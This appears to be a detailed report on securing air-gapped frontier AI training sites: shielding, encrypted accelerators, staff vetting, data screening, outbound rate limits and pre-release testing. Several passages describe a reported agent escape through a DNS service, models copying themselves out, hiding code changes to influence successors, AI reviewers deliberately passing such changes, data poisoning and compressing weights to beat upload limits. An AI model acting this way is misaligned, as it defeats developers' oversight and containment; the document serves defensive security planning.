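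Computers also leak information without any connection. Their circuits give off faint radio waves, and their power consumption varies with the work they do, so a nearby spy with good equipment may be able to reconstruct some of the data. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. The task force requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and equipment that smooths the power supply. It bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing inside the zones.

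Servers that process covered models need a second layer of shielding around their racks. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The task force wants this shielding partly to prevent spying and partly because an advanced model might learn to vary its computer's emissions on purpose and use them as a radio. The shielded racks are expensive, and nobody has reported a frontier model doing this. The task force itself is unsure whether the full 100 decibels are necessary.

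A developer can save money by first deciding which threats a site must guard against. The task force would apply less of ICD 705 to a site that only has to guard against theft of weights and keys than to one that also has to guard against sabotage, escaping models and theft of research methods.

Traffic between sites on the SL5 Network, such as the data centre and an office in San Francisco, has to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one device has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still protects the data. This follows the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two". Both devices need independent validation at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard. The NSA also certifies stronger "Type 1" encryptors, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

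Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone also needs a protected cable route with hardened conduit and alarms. In an ordinary SCIF, only unencrypted traffic needs this protection. The task force extends the requirement to encrypted traffic, so an attacker would have to reach the cable unnoticed before trying to break the encryption.

### Chips that keep data from their own servers

A training server contains several accelerators, which are specialised chips that do the AI computation, and an ordinary processor called the host, which starts programs and moves data. The host runs a large operating system with many possible flaws. It also normally has wide access to the accelerators' memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can try to copy the weights from that memory.

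The draft treats the host as if an attacker already controlled it. Data moves through the server as follows:

1. The data arrives encrypted, and the host passes it to the accelerator without being able to read it.
2. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the part of its memory that it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data and does the computation.
4. It encrypts the results and only then lets the host back in.

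The accelerator has to enforce this itself, so that even someone with full administrative control of the host cannot override it. It needs its own protected storage for keys, including an identity key that the manufacturer builds in. It uses that key for attestation, which means proving to another machine which chip it is and what firmware (built-in control software) it started with. Accelerators working on the same run attest to one another before they exchange data.

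The chips must also encrypt the data they exchange. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so its weights and partial results constantly travel over the cables and connectors between chips. Without encryption, someone who got into the building could attach a device to those connections and record the data.

Inside an enclave, an accelerator should accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed and programs that the company has signed. Firmware matters most because it implements the other protections, so an attacker who replaced it could switch them all off. Even with signatures, a compromised host could run approved operations in an unintended order, and together they could leak data that none would leak alone. The task force calls this a composition attack. One remedy, which researchers demonstrated in 2024 in a design called Ascend-CC, is for the firmware to check the sequence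 of operations. Another is to merge many small operations into larger programs and check each program for leaks. A company can merge operations without its chip supplier's help, but this makes more work for its engineers.

Current chips do not meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected area of the host's processor rather than on the accelerator alone. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. The task force found no current product that prevents composition attacks.

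According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's system should stop an administrator from reading a protected job's memory and an intruder from taking unencrypted weights off a disk. It does not protect against malicious software supplied by the model's own provider or flaws in the code that runs the model. These gaps are more serious in training than in running a finished model, because researchers change training code constantly and each change can introduce a flaw.

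Nvidia's newer Rubin generation can encrypt data across a whole rack of accelerators, including the links between them. According to VentureBeat, those links carry 260 terabytes per second in one Rubin rack, twice the figure for Blackwell. A buyer should ask whether training keeps its full speed with encryption on, whether the protection still depends on the host, and whether it covers links between racks.

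Physical attacks are a separate problem. Accelerators have to decrypt data to compute with it, which leaves it unprotected in the chip and its memory while they do. The task force wants chips that detect attempts to open them and, where appropriate, erase their contents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the most important work in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

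Better chips also have to arrive unaltered. The task force asks companies to inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays and electrical tests, and to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling may miss a few doctored chips in a large order, so companies also have to assess their suppliers and, through contracts, those suppliers' own suppliers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the purchase of components from China.

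### Vetting and two-person rules

Intelligence agencies rely on security clearances, but an AI company cannot grant them. The task force proposes a private substitute in which the company assigns every position one of five "sensitivity levels".

| Level | Typical access | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Level 1 is basic company access | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
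| 3 | More sensitive work | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Higher still | Interviews with the employee and referees; report travel; accept two-person approval |
| 5 | Custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring; special custody rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the SF-86, which applicants for US security clearances complete. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. But it can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use, so a foreign agent with a well-prepared cover story might pass.

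Two-person rules are meant to make up for this weakness. At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights or their keys, and one of them must be a level 5 custodian if the operation is on the weights. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. An attacker would then have to recruit or deceive two employees instead of one.

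The escort requirement looks unworkable for a research company. Only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone. Read literally, these rules would require a weight custodian to escort a level 4 researcher all day, even in an office hundreds of miles from the weights. The company could raise most of its researchers to level 5, but then the highest level would no longer be reserved for a small group. A later version could solve the problem by separating permission to enter an office from permission to enter the data centre.

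In her talk, Thiergart explained why the task force did not simply copy the government's system. She considered US clearances too slow for the industry and pointed out that many of its technical staff, perhaps including some in critical positions, are not US citizens. She also thought that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much and that frontier engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. Each of these concessions weakens the protection. Remote offices create more Red Zones to guard, and a company will find it harder to check the background of someone who grew up abroad. The draft does not yet have an agreed way to judge whether a foreign background check is as good as an American one. State laws in California and Illinois also restrict some of the checks and monitoring the task force has in mind.

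### What changes when a supercomputer becomes an AI data centre

NIST already has security guidelines for scientific supercomputers, the closest older equivalent of AI clusters. In July 2026 it published a draft, SP 800-239, on what would have to change for AI. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides both kinds of facility into four zones: computing, data storage, management and access. Users and data come in from outside through the access zone.

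Access is one of the biggest differences between a supercomputer and a commercial AI data centre. A supercomputer's access zone mainly lets scientists log in and transfer files. A commercial AI data centre's access zone also receives requests for AI services and lets the storage system fetch data from outside, which exposes it to more attacks. An air-gapped training site can drop the public service, and its operator can load the training data in advance, so its access zone could be simpler than a commercial site's. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security AI data centres may also limit how fast data passes through their gateways. The SL5 draft places the same kind of protection around its enclaves.

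The computing zone is harder to protect than a supercomputer's. It packs more accelerators into each rack and links tens of thousands of them over networks that let one machine read another's memory directly. Traffic moves in sudden bursts that may be hard for monitoring software to follow. AI computation also uses less precise numbers than scientific simulation. This saves time and power, but storing a model at one byte per weight instead of two also halves the amount of data a thief has to move.

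AI work also depends on a large number of libraries and tools, many from outside organisations. Each one that runs in a Weight Enclave, and every update to it, must be tested and signed. Thiergart argued in her talk that developers would have to make their systems radically simpler to reach SL5, since every extra component gives an attacker another way in. A developer could begin by listing what its training run uses and removing the rest, which would be worthwhile even without an air gap.

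Broken hardware may cause the most day-to-day trouble. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in such dense clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run lasting several weeks. At an ordinary site, the supplier may diagnose the fault remotely and send a technician. At an air-gapped site, two authorised people must be present, the technician needs an escort, and the replacement part has to pass inspection. The operator must also decide what to do with the old part, which may still hold data or keys. The operator would need a large stock of inspected spares, enough level 5 staff for every shift, and software that saves checkpoints often and works around failed machines.

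Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves out buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff, which NIST is covering in related work. It therefore complements the SL5 draft, which deals mainly with those subjects. Neither draft is binding. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centre security where Thiergart was due to present SL5 and a RAND speaker was due to present a standard for Security Level 3, but being on the programme does not mean that either standard has official approval. The Level 3 standard may prove more useful in the near term, because Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier companies were only moving from level 2 to level 3.

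### RAND's design for running finished models

The secure inference data centres that RAND proposed in August 2026 are also meant to reach SL5, but they only run finished models. RAND built the design around three ideas:

- Partitions divide the system into separate parts, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the others.
- Data diodes connect the parts, so a question can enter by one route and the answer leave by another, with no two-way connection for an intruder to use.
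- Formal verification provides mathematical proof that a component does what its specification requires. RAND applies it to the protocols that carry data between partitions, where a mistake would do most damage.

RAND recommends keeping only the features the job needs and designing them for that purpose, from the overall concept down to the circuits. Verification depends on this simplicity, because engineers can prove properties of a small component that never changes, but nobody could do so for a whole AI software stack that researchers rewrite every week. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so it would not reveal an attack the designers did not anticipate.

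*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, starts with the losses that the operator has to prevent and then removes every step and feature that the work can do without. The resulting data centre, which they compare to a factory, tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software on custom equipment, has no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and keeps very few people on site. They also conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside" (Comer and Young, 2026).

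Almost all of these choices conflict with training. Researchers change the software throughout a run, bring in new data and tasks, and want results quickly. Technicians have to replace failed parts. A training site must also let programs change the weights, whereas an inference site can load them once and keep them fixed. RAND accepts that the restrictions make its centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

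RAND's claim that such centres can be built with today's technology is compatible with the SL5 Task Force's much longer timetable, because RAND has simplified the job until existing tools can protect it, while the task force is trying to protect the job roughly as developers do it now. RAND's design is still a proposal, and the next step would be detailed design and a prototype.

A developer could combine the two approaches by training in a Weight Enclave and moving the finished model to a centre like RAND's for its most sensitive uses. It could also use some of RAND's methods inside the enclave. Pretraining is the stage best suited to them, because the data and most of the software are ready before it begins. A developer willing to freeze the code for weeks at a time could get closer to RAND's level of assurance in pretraining than in RL.

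### Lead times and costs

The chips probably have the longest lead time. Their security features have to be in the design before the manufacturer finalises it for production, and new features take years to develop. The task force doesn't say exactly how long this takes, but it warns that a company cannot influence a supplier's plans retroactively. A developer that wants suitable chips by 2028 or 2029 therefore has to give suppliers its requirements while they are still designing those chips.

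Buildings come next, because shielding is easier to include during construction than to add later. A developer planning a data centre now should decide before the design is final whether it might ever want SL5. It could leave room for shielding, mantraps and separate power supplies without installing everything at once. Vetting and monitoring programmes also take time to set up, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some measures for protecting research secrets to need years of preparation. The task force assumes that all of this is already in place when it promises activation within six months.

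The task force has published no cost estimate. The nearest public figure is roughly $38 million per megawatt, from Amazon's plan for US government data centres. That figure includes the computers and covers both classified and unclassified sites, so it can't be used to isolate the cost of security. At an SL5 site, the extra costs would include shielded rooms and racks, guards, inspected spares, duplicate encryptors, custom chip features and a large vetting department. Slower research might cost more than any of these and is the hardest to estimate without trying it.

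IFP, a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that guidelines for protecting weights be prototyped in a government facility. Developers could use even a small prototype, training a model well below the frontier, to measure how long it takes to approve code, replace parts and clear staff. They could then decide whether the full design was acceptable before spending billions on it.

### What the task force has not settled

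The task force lists its doubts and asks for evidence that might change the requirements. It does not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state. If private vetting is not enough, companies would need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. That would give officials some influence over who works on frontier AI and could exclude many of the foreign researchers Thiergart wants to keep.

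Accreditation is also uncertain. A government official approves an ordinary SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve a Red Zone. That person may come under pressure to overlook a defect because the company wants to start training. The task force acknowledges that self-certification may provide less assurance than government approval.

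Several unresolved technical questions could change the site's layout. The task force has not set the outbound limit for an enclave or decided how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire protection. It is unsure whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and whether checks on the sequence of operations will work for real training. It also has not settled how to handle a failed encryptor. The device should cut the link rather than let unencrypted data through, but a remote office would then lose contact with the data centre.

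The largest omission in version 0.1 is that it contains no measures specific to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The task force recognises that such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the site, and regards it as a new kind of insider. The task force expects future versions to address this danger and notes that defences against states overlap heavily with defences against models.

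The overlap is real for escape, since the September 2026 agent that got out through a misconfigured DNS service could not have done so without an outside connection. Protection is much weaker inside the SL5 Network, where covered models would write and run experiments, and their code might later be signed and enter an enclave. A model trying to influence its successor could hide a change in that code, and reviewers might miss it. If other models did some of the reviewing, they might also miss the change or deliberately let it pass. The vetting levels don't help here because there is no equivalent of a background check for a model.

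The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted saw the same gap, and ranked research into AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Until a later version of the standard covers this, a developer adopting the design should add its own rules that no model may approve code for an enclave, edit the monitoring software or control the signing keys. Thiergart values strong containment because it would allow more time to find a better solution, but she does not expect it to hold a superintelligent model indefinitely.

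## Moving data, code and results across the boundary

An air-gapped training site still needs a steady supply of text, software and spare parts, and its operators need to see results. In the two-network design of the draft SL5 standard, this traffic crosses two boundaries. The outer boundary separates the site from the rest of the world, and most inbound checks belong there because attacks arrive there first. The tightest limits on outbound data belong at the inner boundary, which surrounds each Weight Enclave, because they keep the weights away from everyone else on the site's network.

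### Bringing data and code in

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all external data to wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it has passed screening. With some details added from common practice on isolated networks, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Staff on the low side download or buy the material. They record where each file came from and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
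2. They copy the files to the staging area.
3. Automated tools scan everything for malware and for content meant to corrupt or manipulate an AI model. They check images, audio, configuration files and test questions as well as training text.
4. The tools quarantine anything suspicious, and people decide whether to release or reject it.
5. Two employees carry the approved files across on a drive, or send them over a one-way link. A computer on the high side recomputes each hash and refuses any file that does not match.
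6. If code is going into a Weight Enclave, the company tests and signs it, and the machines there refuse to run anything without a valid signature.

A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the program may still be harmful. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid malicious code in an update, which the company signed and sent to its customers. An AI developer should therefore treat a supplier's signature only as proof of origin, run its own tests and then add its own signature. Where the risk from a supplier is unacceptable, the draft calls for custom development. The AI developer then keeps the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain the component itself.

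### Why screening misses poisoned data

A security tool can run a suspicious program in isolation and watch what it does, but this doesn't work for a poisoned document, which has no effect until a model has learned from it. For example, an attacker might publish a thousand pages recommending a programming shortcut that contains a security flaw. Each page looks like an honest opinion, and the harm comes from their combined effect on a model that hasn't been trained yet. The attacker can test the pages against publicly available detectors before publishing them. Many detectors are also language models, so the poisoned text may fool them too.

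Training sets are too large to check carefully. Suppose a training set has 30 trillion tokens and a reviewer reads 24,000 tokens an hour, or about 300 words a minute. If automated tools wrongly flag one token in a thousand, more than 600 people would need a year to read the 30 billion flagged tokens. If the tools flag only one in a million, a single reviewer could finish in about eight months, but tools that lenient would probably miss more attacks.

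The SL5 Task Force calls reliable detection an open research problem and considers the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Its draft therefore requires companies to isolate incoming data and invest in better detectors. Companies set their own detection thresholds, with stricter ones for training data and infrastructure code. They must also keep samples of the attacks they find and record which version of the detector checked each dataset, so they can rescan old data when detection improves.

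Those records would show a developer which checkpoints were trained on data later found to be poisoned, but the draft sets no procedure for dealing with them. The developer could retrain from an earlier checkpoint, which might cost millions of dollars, or test the model for hidden behaviour and risk missing it.

The draft is also inconsistent about human review. Its overview implies that people review all incoming data, but the detailed requirement covers only data that the automated tools have quarantined, and a company may review just a sample of that. A well-made poisoned page could therefore enter without anyone reading it. A developer could reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of accepted data, and by preferring sources that are hard for an attacker to change, such as licensed books or old web archives.

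Data and code also need to be checked together. An attacker might poison training text so that a model overlooks a particular flaw, then put that flaw in a software library the model will later review. The task force warns about such combined attacks, which separate teams checking data and software could easily miss.

### Drives, one-way links and guards

Removable drives are the simplest way to move data across an air gap, but they can also carry malware. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and investigators believe it entered on a USB drive. A careful site buys its drives through a vetted supplier, uses each one to move data in only one direction, and never lets an inbound drive leave.

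A large training set can be carried on a few hard drives. For example, 30 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up about 120 terabytes, which fits on six 20-terabyte drives. If staff fill all six at once at 250 megabytes a second per drive, writing the data takes about 22 hours, and reading it on the other side at the same speed takes another 22. A data diode running at 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 hours. Because a diode carries data in only one direction, the receiver cannot request lost packets, so the sender has to add redundant data or repeat the transmission. Sending everything twice would take about 53 hours.

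A data diode has no speed advantage over drives for a single large delivery. It is more useful for small, frequent deliveries, such as updates to the stored copy of the web that agents search during reinforcement learning. But an automatic link would break a strict air gap, so a developer that has promised a strict air gap has to use drives.

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a design for a terminal that runs an AI model with no path back to any network. Data arrive through a diode or a receive-only broadcast, and the encryption keys arrive separately over an optical channel. Sending the keys by a separate route is a good idea for a training site too, because an attacker would have to tamper with both routes. But the case for the design is theoretical, and the company behind it has applied for a patent.

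When information has to move in both directions, or someone has to check its content, classified networks use cross-domain solutions. According to NIST's security catalogue, quoted in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, ordinary commercial products generally lack the advanced filtering these need. Specialist firms market them to the US military and intelligence agencies, as Owl Cyber Defense does in *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data*. NIST's catalogue also applies flow control to background services such as DNS. OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot through a service of this kind in September 2026.

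### What has to leave, and who approves it

The two-person rule for the weights comes from the draft standard. The other approvals in this table are one reasonable way to fill in what the draft does not specify.

| Material | Route | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to staff on the site's own network | Rate-limited link out of the enclave | Automatic, with a record of each exchange |
| Progress figures and error logs | Outward diode | Automatic for fixed formats; a person checks anything else |
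| Test results and reports for people outside the air gap | Guard or drive | A reviewer who did not write them |
| Finished weights | Encrypted drives | Two people, including a level 5 custodian |

Fixed formats leave less room for hidden data. A file of 1,000 scores stored as 64-bit numbers can hold 8 kilobytes, and someone could hide data in the last digits of the scores. If the guard rounds each score to three digits, the file can carry only about 1.25 kilobytes.

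*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message leaving the model's servers must match an incoming request. This would prevent an intruder on those servers from sending anything out unprompted. The rule suits questions and answers, but machines produce logs continuously, so logs would need a separate channel or a scheduled request.

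Logs can also be far too large to send. If 100,000 chips each report one kilobyte a second, they produce 100 megabytes a second, which is 1,000 times a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. The site has to analyse most of its logs inside the enclave and send out only summaries and error reports. An engineer who needs a detail that a summary leaves out has to request it and wait.

There is a public precedent for carrying a finished model by hand into an isolated network. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, recounts that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security officers, brought the weights of the model o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier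 that year. A developer releasing a model could carry the weights out of an isolated network in the same way. The developer should encrypt the drives and transport the keys separately.

### A physical limit on outbound data

Model weights are much larger than the text that people need to send out, so a site can make its outbound link fast enough for the text but too slow to carry the weights in any useful time. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that such a limit might protect the weights even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers, since the attacker's skill doesn't affect how much data the link can carry.

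The table assumes 2 terabytes of weights (a trillion weights at two bytes each) and 4 bytes per token of text. It also assumes that the thief does not compress the weights and uses the link's full capacity without interruption.

| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
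| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 25,000 tokens a second |

Even the slowest link in the table carries enough text for more than 3,000 people reading continuously. It also gives staff time to react. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its escaping agent after acknowledging the alert. In that time, a link at 100 kilobytes a second would pass 0.9 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the weights, and a gigabit link would pass more than half of them.

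Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced in May 2025 that the company had introduced preliminary limits of this kind on its connected network. Its systems can block unusual outbound traffic, and Anthropic hopes eventually to lower the limits until a thief would very probably be caught before finishing. In doing this work, the company also had to learn how data left its internal systems. Any developer could start by learning this, because it has to know what normally leaves before it can choose a limit.

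The SL5 draft goes further and requires hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder with an administrator's password can change a software setting but cannot make a slow transmitter send faster. The draft also requires regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out. It lets each company set the limit, since the right figure depends on the model's size and how long the company expects an attacker to remain unnoticed.

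A rate limit alone does not stop a patient thief, because a model may still be valuable after 231 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. A site should therefore add up all the data that has left since training began and investigate when the total exceeds what its staff can explain.

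The limit does not stop a person from carrying data out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. The site therefore has to control its drives and ports as strictly as its network link. The limit also does little to protect research secrets, which RAND noted can leak even through a visible screen.

### How compression and heavy use weaken the limit

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could compress stolen weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, although they tested this mainly on small models. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 16-fold reduction would cut the transfer time from 231 days to about two weeks, and a 100-fold reduction to just over two days. A developer should account for compression when choosing its transfer limit.

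Heavy legitimate use has a similar effect because it forces the developer to raise the limit. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, a link at 100 kilobytes a second supports 500 agents. A company with 5,000 agents would need one megabyte a second, and weights compressed 100-fold could then leave in under six hours. This is a problem for the SL5 design because its main intended user is a company that has handed much of its research to AI agents. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that the weights are much larger than the necessary output and requires other controls if they are not.

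A limit on outgoing data does little to protect model weights at a busy public service. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a post about the work of Rinberg and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights also take up about a terabyte. A limit high enough to serve customers would therefore let the weights out in about a day. Both figures are rough guesses, and a commenter thought each could be anywhere from one to ten terabytes. A training site has no customers, so it can use a much slower link.

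The same commenter asked whether somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A thief who used the whole link would block all the normal traffic, but could use only the spare capacity to avoid being noticed. The time needed for the theft therefore depends on how far the limit is above normal use. If normal traffic fills 80 per cent of a 100-kilobyte link, stealing the uncompressed weights this way would take more than three years. A developer should be wary of setting a generous limit to cope with occasional busy periods.

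The SL5 draft suggests several ways to reduce the normal traffic. The site can remove a model's private reasoning before sending an answer, combine many results into one, or move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. The most capable model could also write just a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

Another approach is to compress the text, which shrinks much more than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to predict each next token, so that only the unexpected parts took up much space. With versions of the model adapted to particular subjects, they losslessly compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size. Text that needed 100 kilobytes a second would then need about 10. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, even weights compressed 100-fold would take 23 days to leave. Compressed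 text looks like random data, so another machine has to decompress it before the guard can inspect it.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model attempts a problem and then sends a larger one ten yes-or-no questions. Each answer is one bit, so the large model sends out only ten bits per problem. On easier tests, the method solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, compared with 7 to 38 per cent on harder tests. According to the post, the method is not ready for production but might eventually let people use a very dangerous model over a link that carries extremely little data.

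Hidden channels, such as radio signals from a server, can also be slow enough to tolerate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model of 70 billion weights would take over three years to leak at 5 kilobits a second. A site may therefore be able to accept some very slow leaks of weights instead of paying to eliminate every one. It could not accept such leaks of encryption keys, because the keys are only a few dozen bytes long.

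### Carrying model updates between two sites

Without a network link between Weight Enclaves, a training run across two sites would depend on couriers with encrypted drives. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each exchange of updates moves 2 terabytes in each direction, and a training step lasts ten seconds. A run that exchanges updates at every step would do so 8,640 times a day and move about 17 petabytes each way, or 200 gigabytes a second. A daily courier would move 2 terabytes each way, an average of 23 megabytes a second.

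MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* mentions two training methods that need much less communication, Streaming DiLoCo and SWARM Parallelism. In the DiLoCo family, each site trains on its own for many steps before the sites combine what they have learned. Even if this works with fairly frequent exchanges over a network, it might not work when the sites train separately for 8,640 steps, so a developer would have to test that on a smaller model first.

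The courier also adds a risk because each drive holds the day's changes to the model, which someone with an earlier copy could use to update that copy. Every trip would need guards, encryption and a record of who had held the drive.

### Packages, patches and broken parts

Most AI software is designed to run with an internet connection. *Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, a white paper on running AI locally, lists common tools that automatically download libraries, containers and model files when a program needs them. Those downloads fail behind an air gap, so the operator has to keep an internal repository of approved packages. A package often depends on dozens of others, and if one is missing, an engineer may have to wait for one small file to go through the whole inbound procedure. Bringing in complete, tested sets of packages at fixed intervals causes fewer delays than approving packages one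 by one.

Security patches need a faster route. Administrators of isolated Windows networks can download updates on a connected server, export them to a drive and import them on an isolated server. A training site could do this weekly and keep an emergency procedure for serious flaws. The operator still has to weigh the risk of leaving a flaw open against the risk of importing a bad patch. Outsiders cannot directly reach most flaws behind an air gap, so the operator usually has time for a few days of testing. A flaw in the sandbox is more urgent because the agents are already inside the air gap.

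Failed hardware is expensive because it usually cannot go back to the supplier. Drives and some chips keep data after the power is off, and a broken device may be unable to erase itself. The US National Security Agency requires classified solid-state drives to be reduced to particles no larger than two millimetres. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no rules on disposal or maintenance, so for now a developer has to use existing government standards.

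If a site has 100,000 accelerators, 5 per cent of them fail each year and a replacement costs $30,000, the operator loses $150 million a year in parts that it can't return under warranty. The supplier also can't examine the broken parts to find out why they failed. A developer should negotiate warranty returns and failure analysis before it buys the chips. The contract could let the site remove and destroy the components that store data and return the rest, or the supplier could send its own vetted engineers to examine failures on site. The engineers should use diagnostic laptops supplied by the site, because a laptop from outside could carry malware in and data out.

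### Staff away from the site

If a training run fails at night, the on-call engineer cannot log in from home and must travel to a secure room to read the error message. She cannot paste the message into a search engine or an outside chatbot, and phones are banned, so she cannot photograph it. Large sites will need night shifts and searchable copies of manuals and programming forums.

People on isolated networks often have two computers, one on each side of the boundary, and regularly want to move small things between them. If moving a paragraph takes two days, some of them will start using their own drives to do it. The site can make inbound transfers fast, since a short text file is easy to check and carries none of the site's secrets. It can promise an answer within an hour for plain text and within a day for a common software package. Outbound requests should go to a reviewer who understands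 the research, because someone who doesn't may approve everything or block everything.

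## Testing a model behind the boundary before release

Behind an air gap, outside testers would face the same searches, escorts and delays as the staff. In return, they could run tests that are too dangerous or too secret for a connected network. A full programme has six steps: freeze a version of the model, admit the testers, measure the model's dangerous capabilities, examine its behaviour and safeguards, decide whether to release it, and export the approved findings.

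### Who tests frontier models now

In the United States, CAISI is the main point of contact. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether a model is able to answer. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

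The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, but NIST does not say how often this has happened. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that CAISI's mandate from June 2025 was to lead unclassified evaluations and to work with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Much of the classified testing therefore probably happens elsewhere. CAISI may now have a new name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and in October UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners.

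UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the automatic filters that block hacking requests. The weights usually stay on the developers' servers, while the agents' commands run in virtual machines at UK AISI.

Politics can interrupt this access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 that month without giving access to any organisation outside the United States. In October Britain's AI minister said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An air gap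 would make such exclusions easier, since a foreign tester would need both an account and permission to enter a building.

Some testers may soon work inside the companies permanently. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for independent external assessments and a board committee to receive the audit reports, but it is voluntary, as Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) notes.

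Embedded evaluators suit an air-gapped site because the company can vet them once, and they can watch the training run as well as test the finished model. But they may grow close to the people they check, and the company controls their access to the site. Their contract should state who pays them, who can remove them and where they can report a concern without the company's consent.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

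President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmarking process measures how well AI models can hack and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in the section setting out these steps authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance,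 so a developer can decline to take part.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not replace biological, chemical or nuclear tests. A high score also does not show whether a model would attack a target outside its instructions. IAPS also notes that the order does not specify how the government will decide which systems are covered.

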